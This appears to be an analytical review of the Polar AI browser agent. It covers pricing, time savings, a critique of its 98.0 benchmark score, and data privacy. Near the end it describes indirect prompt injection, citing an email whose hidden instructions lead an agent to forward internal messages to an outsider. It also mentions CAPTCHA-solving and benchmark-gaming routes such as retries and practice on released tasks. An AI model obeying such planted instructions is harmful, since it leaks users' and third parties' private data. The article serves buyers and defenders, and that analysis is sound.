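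These accounts support Jiang's view that office workers have plenty of repetitive browser tasks to hand over. They don't show how typical the six customers are, and none of the customers says how often Polar fails or how long they spend checking its work. Oliver P. of Sandstone comes closest, praising Polar as one of the few AI tools that don't leave "cleanup behind".

There is little independent evidence about Polar. A reviewer for Consumer Reports spent several days asking Atlas, Comet and Edge's Copilot Mode to book a restaurant, compare laptops and summarise emails, but Polar does not appear to have had a comparable public test. Tabbit bases its review on public information rather than on using the product. Before investing, Madrona's investor used Polar for a few days on long tasks that other agents had failed, and reports that it did not break down.

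A few days is too short to judge a daily workflow. One that fails in 5% of runs has a 77% chance of getting through a five-day trial without failing (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), but about a 32% chance over 22 working days.

### What $20 buys

Polar charges credits for the agent's work, and longer tasks use more. When Tabbit checked on 13 October 2026, free users got 3,000 credits at the start and 100 more each day, with a cap of 1,000. The Pro plan added 10,000 credits a month for $20. The Team plan cost $50 per person and included 25,000 shared credits per person, so both paid plans charged a fifth of a cent per credit.

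It is unclear how many credits a typical Polar task uses. Strawberry, whose AI browser also uses credits, warns customers that an allowance does not guarantee a particular number of work hours, because use depends on the task and the model, and the same is presumably true of Polar. The best way to estimate a workflow's monthly use is to run it once and multiply the credits it used by the number of runs planned for the month.

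Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026) reports the average cost of running different models on 180 long tasks on live websites. Browser Use's own agent cost 11 cents a task. GPT-6.1 Sol, the model with the highest score, cost $1.92 at its "high" setting, and GPT-6 Astra cost $10.77. The table uses these averages to show how many runs $20 would cover, and the total cost of running a task once on each of 22 working days or every hour for 30 days.

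| Agent or model | Cost per task | Tasks for $20 | 22 daily runs | 720 hourly runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use's own agent | $0.11 | about 180 | $2.42 | $79 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, high | $1.26 | about 15 | $28 | $907 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | $1.92 | about 10 | $42 | $1,382 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | $10.77 | 1 | $237 | $7,754 |

Polar's own costs are unknown, and a daily email summary should be much cheaper than a long research task. Browser Use's figures also exclude searches and the browser itself, although the company rents out browsers for only six cents an hour. Still, models differ so much in cost that Polar's choice of model could determine whether a $20 subscription covers a daily workflow. The model's settings also affect the cost. GPT-6.1 Sol cost 75 cents a task at "low", well under half its cost at "high".

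If Polar sold credits at model cost, an 11-cent task would use 55 credits and a $1.92 task would use 960. A free user's 100 daily credits would then cover the cheaper task every day, but would cover the more expensive one only about every ten days. Polar may well charge more to cover its other expenses, or less to attract customers.

How often a task runs can affect its cost as much as the choice of model. Browse AI, a service that monitors web pages, tells customers that checking a page daily uses about 30 credits a month and checking it hourly uses closer to 720. Polar's 10,000 monthly Pro credits, spread over 720 runs, come to about 14 per run, worth less than three cents. Hourly schedules therefore make sense only for very short checks. Overnight tasks can save money by using a slower, cheaper model, since nobody is waiting for the results. In Browser Use's tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash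 took a median of 17.5 minutes a task, about twice as long as GPT-6.1 Terra, but cost only 18 cents.

The price of an existing workflow can also change. In September 2026, Perplexity put Comet's browser control behind credits, which angered subscribers who already paid for its Pro plan, according to Cubbins (2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason to abandon the browser*). A company that builds dozens of workflows in one product will find it harder to leave if the price goes up.

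### Time saved per run

For many users, the subscription will cost less than the time they spend checking the agent's work. A simple formula gives the average time saved per run:

S = T − C − pR

Here T is the time the task takes by hand, C is the time spent checking the agent's result, p is the share of runs that fail, and R is the time lost to each failure. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand, checking takes five minutes, and one run in ten fails. If a failure means doing the work again by hand, R is 30 minutes and the average saving is 30 − 5 − 3 = 22 minutes. If a failure sends wrong prices to customers and takes four hours to fix, the average saving is 30 − 5 − 24 = 1 minute.

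The agent is equally reliable in both cases. If each failure loses 30 minutes, the agent would still save time overall if it failed in 80% of its runs, but if each failure loses four hours, it wastes time overall once the failure rate exceeds about 10.4%.

If writing and testing the workflow takes two hours, saving 22 minutes per run makes up for that time after six runs. Saving one minute per run would take 120 runs, or more than five months at one run per working day, and the website may well have changed by then. One minute of an employee's time at $40 an hour is worth about 67 cents, so a model cost of $1.92 would turn that saving into a loss.

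More checking can be worthwhile if it happens before the agent does anything irreversible. In the pricing example, the user could spend ten minutes reviewing the messages before they go out. If this catches every error and fixing a failed run then takes only 30 minutes, the average time saved rises from one minute to 17. The best place for a check is therefore just before the agent sends something, even though this means the workflow can't finish on its own.

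The formula also assumes that someone would otherwise do the task by hand just as often. Suppose an employee spends 30 minutes once a week looking at competitors' prices and replaces this with a daily workflow. Five checks take 25 minutes, and with the same failure rate and 30 minutes per repair, repairs take another 15 on average. The employee now spends ten minutes more each week, though fresher prices may justify the extra time.

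The best candidates are frequent tasks whose results are quick to check and whose mistakes are easy to fix. Copying rent payments into a spreadsheet fits well if the total can be compared with a bank statement, since checking one number can reveal many errors. A weekly market map also fits, provided each claim links to its source and nobody acts on the map without checking it first.

Email summaries are harder to judge because, while a user can easily check what a summary includes, finding out what it left out means reading the inbox, which takes about as long as doing without the summary. Summaries work best when missing a message for a day would do little harm. Automating recurring outreach saves a lot of typing, but a mistake reaches other people immediately. It would be safer for the agent to find the recipients and draft the messages overnight, and for the user to send them in the morning.

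## What the benchmark scores show

Whether a workflow saves time depends heavily on how often it fails. The closest thing to a failure rate on Polar's homepage is a chart of benchmark scores, which compare agents on a fixed set of tasks. Polar puts itself first with 98.0. The chart also lists two competing products, Aside (75.5) and Browser Use (70.0), and two models, GPT-5.4 (60.8) and Claude Opus 4.6 (44.5). Its two tabs are named after public tests, "Odysseys" and "BU Bench V1".

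### Which test the 98.0 belongs to

The five scores almost certainly come from Odysseys, because Opus 4.6's 44.5 exactly matches the result Jang and colleagues published for it on that benchmark. *Browser Agent Benchmark* (Yue, 2026) reports a score of 62.0 for the same model on BU Bench V1. Tabbit seems to be mistaken in attributing the 98.0 to BU Bench V1.

The 98.0 is probably the share of tasks completed in full, as Opus 4.6's 44.5 is. Odysseys has 200 tasks, so that share must be a multiple of 0.5. Scores of 98.0, 75.5 and 70.0 would mean 196, 151 and 140 completed tasks. If these three scores were averages with partial credit, each would have about a one-in-five chance of ending in .0 or .5, and the chance of all three doing so would be less than 1%.

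The source of the 60.8 for GPT-5.4 is harder to identify. The score doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 200, and Jang and colleagues measured 33.5% for tasks completed in full and 55.4% with partial credit. *Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Hong Kong, reports the nearest published result, 60.1% for GPT-5.4 in a harness the team built. The chart cites no source, but a later run of the same system could have produced 60.8. If so, the chart compares GPT-5.4 in a specially designed harness with Opus 4.6 in a basic one. When both models used the basic harness, Opus 4.6 scored higher.

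Polar's homepage does not identify the model used for the 98.0 score, the judge, the step limit or who ran the test. Jang and colleagues' results do not include Polar, so the company probably ran the test itself. Jang and colleagues ran every model on virtual machines with Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Polar ran only on macOS at launch, so its test setup must have differed from theirs unless the company has an unreleased Linux version.

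### Tasks and rubrics in Odysseys

Jang and colleagues, four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, released Odysseys in April 2026. They recruited 248 people in the United States and Britain, who labelled 2,380 pieces of their own Chrome history, such as comparing flights or looking up a price on a menu. The researchers discarded pieces that were vague, inaccurate or unsuitable and kept 696.

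GPT-5.4 combined related pieces of browsing history into 90 longer tasks and wrote 80 hard tasks inspired by individual pieces. The researchers wrote the other 30 and reviewed every task. The tasks therefore start from things people really did online, but a language model wrote most of the finished instructions, which average 272 words. Agents carry out the tasks on live websites, starting from a Google search page.

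In one of the easy tasks, the user is setting up a kitchen. The agent has to find a recipe for roasted Brussels sprouts with Parmesan and balsamic vinegar, check whether Le Creuset sells its 5.5-quart Dutch oven in light green, play a YouTube video about whether a dishwasher needs an air gap, and leave all three pages open. One rubric item requires a recipe page that shows both ingredients, with the title, oven temperature and cooking time. Another requires the agent to confirm on Le Creuset's product page whether that size comes in light green. The 200 tasks have 1,225 rubric items, with three to twelve per task.

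Another task is closer to what a recruiter might give Polar. The user wants a spreadsheet of exactly ten New York surgeons who repair knee ligaments, with each surgeon's profile page open in its own tab and a note on which hospitals appear most often. GPT-5.4 met all six rubric items in 93 steps.

Each run gets two scores. The average score gives partial credit, while the perfect rate counts only tasks in which the agent met every item. In an early draft of the paper, Jang and colleagues give the example of a trip from Pittsburgh to California in which the agent met seven of eight items. That run earns 88% toward the average score and nothing toward the perfect rate. The zero makes sense if the trip has no hotel, but it may be harsh if the agent only left out a detail.

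The table shows some of the results from April. "Score per step" is what Jang and colleagues call trajectory efficiency.

| Model | Perfect rate | Perfect rate on hard tasks | Average score | Steps per task | Score per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 11.0% | 68.9% | 81.3 | 1.06% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 3.7% | 55.4% | 64.4 | 1.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0% | 1.8% | 49.8% | 80.4 | 0.79% |
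| Qwen-3.5-9B | 13.5% | 4.6% | 42.6% | 78.3 | 0.75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.5% | 1.8% | 38.4% | 41.7 | 1.12% |

Opus 4.6's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If it had missed items at random, its average score of 68.9% over about six items per task would have given a perfect rate of about 10% (0.689⁶·¹ ≈ 0.10). Its actual rate was more than four times that, because it completed 44 of 45 easy tasks and only 12 of 109 hard ones. A perfect rate of 98% allows four failures in total, so Polar would have had to complete at least 105 of the hard tasks.

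### Efficiency and the step limit

To calculate trajectory efficiency, Jang and colleagues divide the average rubric score for each task by the number of steps the agent took, then average the results over all tasks. An agent that meets every rubric item in 50 steps gets 2% per step, and one that needs 100 steps gets 1%. An agent that gives up early can get a misleadingly high score. GPT-5.4 mini had a higher trajectory efficiency than Opus 4.6, although it completed less than a quarter as many tasks.

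A score is hard to interpret without knowing its step limit. The researchers stopped every run after 100 steps, and Opus 4.6 reached that limit on 39% of tasks. When they allowed 200 steps with the same model and harness, its perfect rate rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. The rate was still rising at the end, gaining more than nine points between steps 180 and 200.

More steps don't help every model. On 76 hard tasks, Opus 4.6 went from about 10% at 100 steps to about 65% at 200. Qwen-3.5-9B, a much smaller model, had completed one task by step 100 and no more by step 200. It kept switching between tabs without getting closer to an answer.

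Polar advertises fifteen-hour tasks, so the company probably did not stop its own agent after 100 steps, or about half an hour at Opus 4.6's speed. If so, the fairer comparison for Polar's 98.0 is Opus 4.6's 76.5, which would cut Polar's lead from 53.5 points to 21.5. Extra steps alone could not have closed the rest of the gap. Jang and colleagues calculate that Opus 4.6's perfect rate would have been 86% even if all its unfinished runs had eventually succeeded.

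### How often the judge is wrong

The grader is a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and it makes mistakes. For each rubric item, it receives the requirement, a list of the agent's actions and every screenshot from the run, and replies with "success" or "failure". Under its instructions, an item fails if a website blocked the agent, for example with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

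Jang and colleagues had people check 120 of Opus 4.6's runs. For the perfect rate, people agreed with about 90% of the judge's passes (precision 0.901), and the judge passed 97% of the runs that people considered perfect (recall 0.970). Overall, about 93% of its verdicts matched the human ones (accuracy 0.926).

These three numbers also determine how often the judge passes a run that really failed. Let *q* be the share of the checked runs that people considered perfect, and *f* the share of failed runs that the judge passes. The judge correctly passes 0.970*q* of all runs. Since 9.9% of its passes are wrong, it wrongly passes

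*f*(1 − *q*) = 0.970*q* × 0.099/0.901 ≈ 0.107*q*

It also wrongly fails 0.030*q*. Together the two kinds of error make up 7.4% of all runs:

0.107*q* + 0.030*q* = 0.074

This gives *q* ≈ 0.54 and *f* ≈ 0.107 × 0.54/0.46 ≈ 0.126, so people considered about 65 of the 120 runs perfect, and the judge passed 63 of them. It also passed about 7 of the 55 failures, or about 13%.

An agent that really completes a share *t* of the tasks can therefore expect a score of

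0.970*t* + 0.126(1 − *t*)

The expected score for a flawless agent is 97.0, because the judge would wrongly fail about six of its 200 runs. The expected score is about 92.8 for an agent with a true success rate of 95%, and about 88.6 for one with a true success rate of 90%.

Polar's 98.0 is slightly above the expected score for a flawless agent, given the judge's errors, but chance could easily explain the difference. If those errors are independent, a flawless agent would score 98 or more in about 28% of runs of the benchmark, while an agent that actually completes 95% of tasks would do so in far fewer than one in a thousand. So if Polar used the same tasks, judge and rules, and ran each task once, its score would mean that it completed nearly all the tasks.

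The judge's error rates may be different for Polar's runs, though. The measured rates come from one model and a fairly small sample. With 7 wrong passes in 55, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 24%. The checked runs were also easier than the test as a whole, since the judge passed about 58% of them but only 44.5% of all Opus 4.6's runs.

A judge can easily detect a missing document, Opus 4.6's most common failure. If Polar's agent instead produced a complete spreadsheet with one wrong price, the judge might pass it. But the judge would have to be extremely lenient for this to explain much of the score, since an agent with a true success rate of 80% would score 98% only if the judge passed all its successes and 90% of its failures. A difference in how Polar ran the test would more plausibly explain an inflated score than ordinary errors by the same judge.

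### Retries, judges and practice

Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds would be enough to turn a good score into a nearly perfect one. Browser Use ran the same model five times on 106 tasks. The model succeeded every time on 64 tasks and never on 2, and its results on the other 40 varied from run to run. A single run scored about 85%, but the model solved 104 tasks (98%) at least once.

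This matters to a customer because a scheduled workflow normally gets one attempt. A score that includes retries is fair if the agent can recognise its own failures, as a good harness should, because retrying is then part of the product. But if someone else picks the successful attempt afterwards, the score reflects performance the customer won't get.

Using a different judge can also change a score substantially. Browser Use gave the same 104 finished runs to 11 judges. The judges unanimously passed 48 runs and failed 9, but they disagreed about the other 47. Two companies could therefore test the same agent with different judges and accurately report very different scores.

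Because Jang and colleagues released the Odysseys tasks, a company could also practise on them. It could watch its agent fail on the baseball trip, add an instruction that fixes the problem, and run the test again. Some of these changes would also help customers, but others would only improve results on those 200 tasks. Nothing suggests that Polar's score depends on retries, a lenient judge or this kind of practice, but outsiders can't rule them out without a description of the test.

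### BU Bench V1 and its successor

Browser Use, one of the competitors in Polar's chart, made the other benchmark that Polar names, BU Bench V1, and published it in January 2026. The test has 100 tasks, with 20 from Browser Use and 20 from each of four older tests. Browser Use's tasks involve awkward parts of web pages, such as complicated forms and items the agent has to drag. The others involve searching for information and moving through websites. The company removed tasks that were too easy or that no agent ever completed, and it encrypts the task set to keep it out of models' training data.

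At launch, Browser Use's own cloud agent scored highest, at 78%. According to Yue, part of its lead came from the company's browser infrastructure, including proxies that disguise automated traffic and software that solves CAPTCHAs. A benchmark on live websites therefore also measures how well an agent gets past the sites' defences. Polar's agent might also benefit from running in an ordinary browser on a person's computer, which looks less suspicious than a browser in a data centre.

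The BU Bench V1 judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each run true or false, and its verdicts matched human ones on 87% of 200 runs. Yue prefers true-or-false verdicts because language models tend to give middling marks to good and bad work alike. Jang and colleagues avoid that problem by asking for a yes or no on each rubric item. Their comparison used longer tasks, where a judge can miss more. An older judge that gave one verdict per run agreed with people 75% of the time, compared with 93% for the rubric-based perfect rate.

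Browser Use has since adopted rubrics too. Its Browser Use Bench v2.1, the source of the model costs given earlier, has 180 tasks, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, checks each run against a weighted rubric. In the results updated on 29 October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol led with 81.3, and Polar was not listed. Sol's score is an average that includes partial credit, so it can't be compared directly with Polar's 98.0 or any other perfect rate. On Odysseys, partial credit made a 24-point difference for Opus 4.6.

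A company that sells an agent has an obvious reason to design tests that its agent does well on, and Browser Use's agent led both of its earlier benchmarks when they came out. In the new table, the agent scores 72.9, behind eight models from other companies, and Browser Use emphasises its low cost instead. Publishing this result makes the benchmark more credible. However, the other models ran in a different harness from Browser Use's agent, so the scores don't compare the models alone.

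### Harness, model or more time

Aspiring for Intelligence attributes Polar's results mostly to its harness, but the chart can't show whether this is right, because Polar and Opus 4.6 may differ in several ways. Other tests have changed one thing at a time, or nearly so.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit, from 100 to 200 | Opus 4.6 and its harness | Odysseys | 44.5 | 76.5 | Jang and colleagues |
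| Harness, from a basic one to Webwright | GPT-5.4 | Odysseys | 33.5 | 60.1 | Lu and colleagues |
| Model, from Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 | Browser Use's open-source library | BU Bench V1 | 62.0 | 80.0 | Yue |
| Reasoning effort, from "low" to "max" | GPT-6 Luna | Browser Use Bench v2.1 | 36.2 | 69.2 | Browser Use |

The gains can't be added together because they come from different tests and partly overlap. For example, a better model may need fewer steps and so benefit less from a higher step limit. But each gain is large enough to matter, and only one comes from the harness.

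Webwright raised GPT-5.4's score by almost 27 points, which is the best outside evidence that a harness can greatly improve a model's results. With Webwright, GPT-5.4 writes small programs that control the browser instead of choosing each click from a screenshot, so a single step can fill in a whole form. Before it can finish, it must rerun its final program from a clean start and check the result. It also summarises its history every 20 steps.

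It is less clear evidence for Polar's particular design. Madrona emphasises several agents working in parallel, but Lu and colleagues used a single agent and about a thousand lines of code. They argue that elaborate harnesses become less useful, and even get in the way, as models improve. If they are right, competitors could copy much of the benefit of Polar's harness fairly easily. But Webwright's 60.1% is far below 98%, so Polar may have something the simpler system lacks. A step in Webwright can also contain many actions, so its 100-step limit was more generous than the limit in the original test.

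Polar's chart looks dated because newer models score higher. Polar launched at the end of July 2026 and compared itself with two models that Jang and colleagues had tested by April. In June, Browser Use reported that Claude Fable 5 completed 80 of the 100 tasks in BU Bench V1, 18 points more than Opus 4.6. Of its 20 failures, 16 were wrong results and four ran out of time. The run was expensive, at $580.87 in model fees, or nearly $6 a task. If Polar used a model of that generation, some of its lead over Opus 4.6 comes from the underlying model.

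A fair test of Polar's harness would run the same model in Polar and in the harness that Jang and colleagues used, with the same limit on time or cost. A limit on steps would not work well for Polar. If ten agents each take 50 steps at the same time, the user waits about as long as for 50 steps but pays for 500.

### What Odysseys leaves out

Odysseys does not test work inside logged-in accounts, Polar's main selling point. Jang and colleagues removed pieces of browsing history that required a login, first with a language model and then by hand. They also instructed GPT-5.4, which wrote the 80 hard tasks, to use only public pages.

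The omission is reasonable for a public benchmark, because researchers can't share other people's email accounts. But an agent could score 100% without searching a customer database, finding the right conversation in an inbox or dealing with an expired session. Office software also looks different for each company and user, while a recipe page looks roughly the same to every visitor.

The subjects of the tasks also differ from Polar's market. Online shopping appears in 43 of the tasks and travel in 38, more than any other subject. Jiang thinks people do these kinds of consumer tasks too rarely to change browsers for them. Many of the skills carry over, since comparing suppliers is much like comparing hotels. But a high score on Odysseys is better evidence for Polar's market maps and competitor readouts than for its LinkedIn outreach, which requires a login and sends messages to real people.

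Another benchmark, MyPCBench, tests something closer to what Polar promises. It gives the agent a desktop with a consistent user identity, a history and logged-in accounts, and sets 184 tasks in 17 web applications and the programs around them. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026) lists the best result as 62.0% of tasks completed perfectly, by Claude Opus 4.8. That figure dates from July and was reported by the entrant itself. A buyer would learn more about Polar from a score on this test than from another point on Odysseys.

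### Polar's absence from outside leaderboards

No outside organisation appears to have reproduced the 98.0. Tabbit, a competitor, found no independent reproduction by October 2026. It seems to have assigned the score to the wrong benchmark, but the public leaderboards are consistent with its finding. Polar is not among the leaders that Yutori named for six benchmarks in August. In Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, it is not in the top three on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long desktop tasks, or on GAIA, a test of general assistants.

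Polar's absence from these lists doesn't mean it performed badly. Many of the tests cover whole desktops or let models use tools other than a browser, and a small company may not have entered them. Scores near 98% are also possible on web tasks. In August, an agent called Hark led Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, with a score of 97.7% as judged by people. Those tasks are shorter, however, and even a task classed as hard can take as few as 11 steps.

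The leaderboard percentages also mean little without their test conditions. In July, Yutori listed Claude Opus 4.8 as the leader on OSWorld 2.0 with 20.6%, counting only fully completed tasks. Steel later listed Claude Fable 5.1 with 77.9% on the same benchmark. Better models probably explain some of the difference, but a change in the scoring method could explain much of it.

Polar could have its result checked cheaply. Jang and colleagues have published their tasks and scoring programs, and 100 steps with Opus 4.6 cost them about $2.50, so running all 200 tasks with a 100-step limit would cost at most about $500. A longer run or a newer model would cost more, but still little for a company with Polar's funding. Steel accepts new scores from anyone who can verify them, and its *Browser Agent Leaderboards, rebuilt* refers contributors to a guide on what evidence to provide. Useful evidence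 from Polar would include the recording of every run, the judge's verdict on each rubric item, the model, the number of attempts and the total cost.

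## What data leaves the user's computer

Polar's agent can access logged-in accounts, so it can see some of the most private pages people open at work. Under Polar's privacy policy, as TechRepublic reported on 3 August 2026, browsing history, bookmarks, cookies, imported passwords and local storage (data that websites save in the browser) generally stay on the user's device. But while the agent works on a task, both Polar and its model providers may receive the user's prompts and files, the conversation history, the results of the agent's tools, screenshots and page context.

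Keeping a cookie on the device stops other people from using it to log in, but it does not protect the contents of a logged-in page once the agent has sent a screenshot of it.

### The data in one task

Suppose a property manager asks Polar to list the tenants who are more than 30 days behind on rent. This is a realistic use, since a testimonial on Polar's homepage mentions tenant records.

| Data | Where it may go | In this task |
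|---|---|---|
| Cookies | Only to the sites that set them | The login to the rent software |
| Imported passwords | Generally nowhere, except to log in to a site | Not needed unless the login expires |
| Prompt | Polar and model providers | The request for a list of late payers |
| Screenshots and page context | Polar and model providers | The rent roll, including tenants who paid on time |
| Files | Polar and model providers | A lease that the agent opens to check a due date |
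| Tool results | Polar and model providers | Rows that the agent copies from the payment table |
| Conversation history | Polar and model providers | The request and the steps so far |

The data probably goes through Polar's servers before it reaches a model, because Polar charges credits for the agent's work and has to measure it. According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, an AI assistant in Firefox sends the full prompt to a Mozilla server, which forwards it to another company's model. If Polar works the same way, at least two companies receive the rent roll, and either could keep a copy.

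A workflow that runs every working day sends about 1,800 screenshots a month if each run takes 81 steps, Opus 4.6's average on Odysseys, and the agent sends one screenshot per step. Models don't retain earlier calls, so the harness has to resend whatever history the next step needs. The same tenant's name may leave the computer dozens of times in a single run.

The word "generally" in the policy also matters, because some features need to send information from the browsing history off the device. Madrona's investor asks Polar for a to-do list based on the week's browsing, and a model on a provider's server needs some information about the pages to write that list. Mozilla's assistant searches the titles and addresses in a user's history, opens relevant pages in the background and adds their content to the prompt. Polar may do this differently, but even if the history file stays on the device,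 much of its content could leave in prompts.

### Other people's information

A salesperson who looks up one customer may send Polar the details of hundreds. Suppose a database lists 500 customers, 25 to a page, and the agent reads the pages in order. If the customer is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the agent will open 10.5 pages on average and see about 260 people's details. Using the database's search box might reduce this to a handful, and a connector could return a single record. Taking fewer steps therefore often improves privacy and costs less.

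It is harder to limit what the agent sees in an inbox, because unrelated messages appear side by side. A screenshot that the agent takes to find an invoice might also show a colleague's sick note or an applicant's salary demands. To write a daily email summary, one of Polar's own examples, the model has to read messages from everyone who has written to the user. The inbox may also contain login codes and password reset links, which can leave the device even if the saved passwords don't.

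The people in these screenshots have not agreed to Polar's policy, and most will never know that Polar received their data. The user may not have the right to share it. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, generally requires an employer to have a contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf. TechRepublic advises companies to start with synthetic data and test accounts with narrow permissions. For the rent task, this could mean a copy of the software with twenty invented tenants.

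### What model providers promise

Polar says its commercial agreements prohibit model providers from training on customer data and require "zero data retention", subject to limited exceptions. Zero data retention means that the provider keeps neither the request nor the answer once it has responded. This is separate from the training ban, since a provider could store a document for a month to check for misuse without ever training on it.

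DuckDuckGo gives people anonymous access to several companies' AI models. All its providers agree not to use prompts and answers to develop their models, and to delete the data within 30 days, with limited exceptions for safety and legal compliance. Only some of the models come with zero data retention. Under a 30-day limit, a provider could hold all 1,800 screenshots from a month of rent checks at once, while under zero retention it would hold only the request in progress, unless an exception applied. Polar's exceptions may resemble DuckDuckGo's, but their exact scope matters to anyone who handles medical or legal records.

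DuckDuckGo also sends requests on its users' behalf, so the providers don't see the users' IP addresses. This would protect Polar's users less, since a screenshot of a logged-in account often shows the account holder's name.

A training ban rules out the kind of arrangement that Anthropic (2025) introduced for consumer accounts, in which users choose whether their chats may train its models and Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree. Polar's agreements cover only what Polar sends to its providers, so if the property manager pastes the finished list into a personal Claude account, that account's settings apply.

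### What Polar itself may keep

The provider agreements bind the model providers but do not limit what Polar does with data on its own systems. TechRepublic does not report a similar promise from Polar about storing user data or training models on it.

Under the code editor Zed's terms of use, "Zed and its AI Providers" may not keep or use customer data to improve or train their products unless the customer opts in. The clause covers both recipients of the data but restricts only that purpose, so it would not by itself stop Zed from keeping data for another reason, such as investigating a fault.

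The question was simpler for Atlas because OpenAI made both the browser and the models. Atlas had a setting, off by default, that controlled whether OpenAI could train on the pages people browsed. Polar's customers need to know what both the browser maker and the model makers may do with their data, because a promise from one doesn't cover the other.

Polar has ordinary reasons to keep some data. Users may want to return to an old conversation, and a saved workflow needs its prompt. Records of failed tasks would help engineers find out why the agent got stuck. They would also be valuable for training, because few companies have examples of real office work inside private accounts. This gives Polar an incentive to keep the records, but it is not evidence that Polar trains on them.

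In *Researcher flags privacy concerns over Polar browser's data policies* (31 August 2026), Sudhanshu K reported that a privacy researcher had reviewed Polar's policies on data sharing, retention and training and warned against using it as a primary browser. Polar recommends making it the primary browser so that its agent has recent context on the user's work.

The policy TechRepublic described four weeks earlier supports the concern about sharing, since it allows screenshots and files to go to Polar and to model providers. The promises about retention and training apply to the providers, so they would not settle a concern about Polar's own copies.

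Using Polar as a main browser can expose more data than using it only for tasks. The recent context that Polar advertises has to come from ordinary browsing, and a model must receive it in some form to use it. A main browser is also usually logged in to a person's bank and medical accounts, so a badly worded task could lead the agent there. If only agent tasks send data, though, reading the news in Polar without using the agent should send nothing to a model.

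Users can reduce the risk by logging in to Polar only with the accounts a task needs. According to Jiang, most users already keep another main browser, which makes this fairly easy. Polar then has less information about their work, so they may have to explain more in each prompt.

### What a SOC 2 audit examines

Outsiders can record what a browser sends, but they can't see what the company's servers keep. For example, the AI shopping extension Phia sent the content of web pages to its maker's servers to find out whether a site was a shop. Fortune (2025) called the amount of personal data highly unusual and a possible major privacy violation. Phia replied that it had never stored the data and now logged only web addresses. It also pointed out that Chrome users had accepted a notice that the extension could "read and change all your data on all websites". The notice didn't describe what the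 extension actually sent.

SOC 2 is a type of audit report developed by the American Institute of CPAs, a professional body for accountants, according to Browser Use's *SOC 2*. It evaluates a company's controls, which are the rules and technical measures it uses to protect data. A Type I report covers the controls at one point in time, while a Type II report covers how they worked over a period, typically six months. For example, a Type II auditor might check whether every employee who left during that period lost access to customer data.

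On 3 August, TechRepublic described Polar's SOC 2 compliance as still in progress. By 21 October, Polar's homepage called the product "SOC 2 Type II certified". The eleven weeks between those dates are shorter than a typical audit period, but the audit period could have begun before August. If it lasted six months, it must have begun by 21 April, when the company's product was still Composer. A shorter period could have covered Polar alone. Polar's statement includes no date, scope or auditor, whereas Browser Use names Accorp Partners as its auditor.

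The scope of Polar's audit matters because a SOC 2 report does not have to cover all five possible subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For example, BillionToOne's *IT Security Compliance* reports a Type II examination for security. If Polar's audit also covered only security, it would give some evidence of how well the company protects stored screenshots, but little evidence of whether it should store them. A company could keep every screenshot for ten years and still pass such an audit if it protected them well.

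A SOC 2 report also doesn't show that an agent will choose the right recipient for an email. Companies considering Polar should ask for the full report, which would give them much more information than the word "certified" on a homepage, including the period and subjects covered and any controls that failed.

### Nine browser assistants under test

*Big Help or Big Brother?*, a UC Davis study led by doctoral student Yash Vekaria, examined nine AI browser assistants: ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, HARPA.AI, MaxAI, Merlin, Monica, Perplexity, Sider and TinaMind. The researchers presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

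The team opened public pages and private ones behind a login, such as a health portal with a patient's past visits. They asked each assistant a harmless question about the page and checked what it collected. Some assistants collected only what was visible on the screen, while others took the page's full code and text, including medical history and diagnoses. Merlin also collected what users typed into forms. When Vekaria filled in a form on the website of the IRS, the American tax agency, Merlin sent off the Social Security number.

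Some data also went to companies that had no part in answering the question. Merlin and TinaMind shared information with Google Analytics, and Merlin included users' questions word for word. HARPA.AI and MaxAI sent information to Mixpanel, whose "session replays" can reproduce what a user did on screen.

To test what the assistants remembered, the researchers invented a rich young man from Southern California who liked horses. They visited pages that hinted at these traits, such as about ten pages of expensive vintage cars, and then asked questions like "Am I rich?" They repeated the questions in a new tab to see whether the information carried over. Monica and Sider built a profile of the user and used it even outside the original context. HARPA.AI used its profile only within that context, and TinaMind and Perplexity did not build one.

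The study did not include Polar, and BGR's *AI Web Browsers Are Spying On You* stresses that the study covered only extensions, not AI browsers, so it is not evidence of how Polar behaves. It does show that products with similar functions can collect very different amounts of data. Polar's developers must also choose how much of a page to collect. A screenshot of the rent roll contains only the rows on the screen, but the page's full text might include every tenant.

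Perplexity's extension was the most private of the nine because its server fetched the page itself, without the user's login, instead of receiving it from the user's browser. The server could therefore access only the public version. This method wouldn't work for Polar's main use, because the server would get a login page instead of the property manager's rent roll.

The researchers also suggested that assistants avoid pages with words such as "cancer" or "health", and that browsers offer models that run on the user's device. A word filter would be awkward for a hospital recruiter. A model on the device could keep the rent roll on the computer, but small models have been much less capable. Qwen-3.5-9B, which can run on a good laptop, completed less than a third as many Odysseys tasks as Opus 4.6.

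## Hostile instructions in web pages and the limits on the agent

In an indirect prompt injection, someone places text in a web page, email or document, and an agent mistakes it for an instruction from its user. Running the model on the user's own device would keep the rent roll away from Polar and its providers, but it would not stop these attacks. According to Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, a local model that reads untrusted content is just as exposed as one in the cloud.

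Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for agents to forward internal messages to an outsider. When a user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads this email along with the others and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to know who uses an agent, because they can send the same email to a thousand people.

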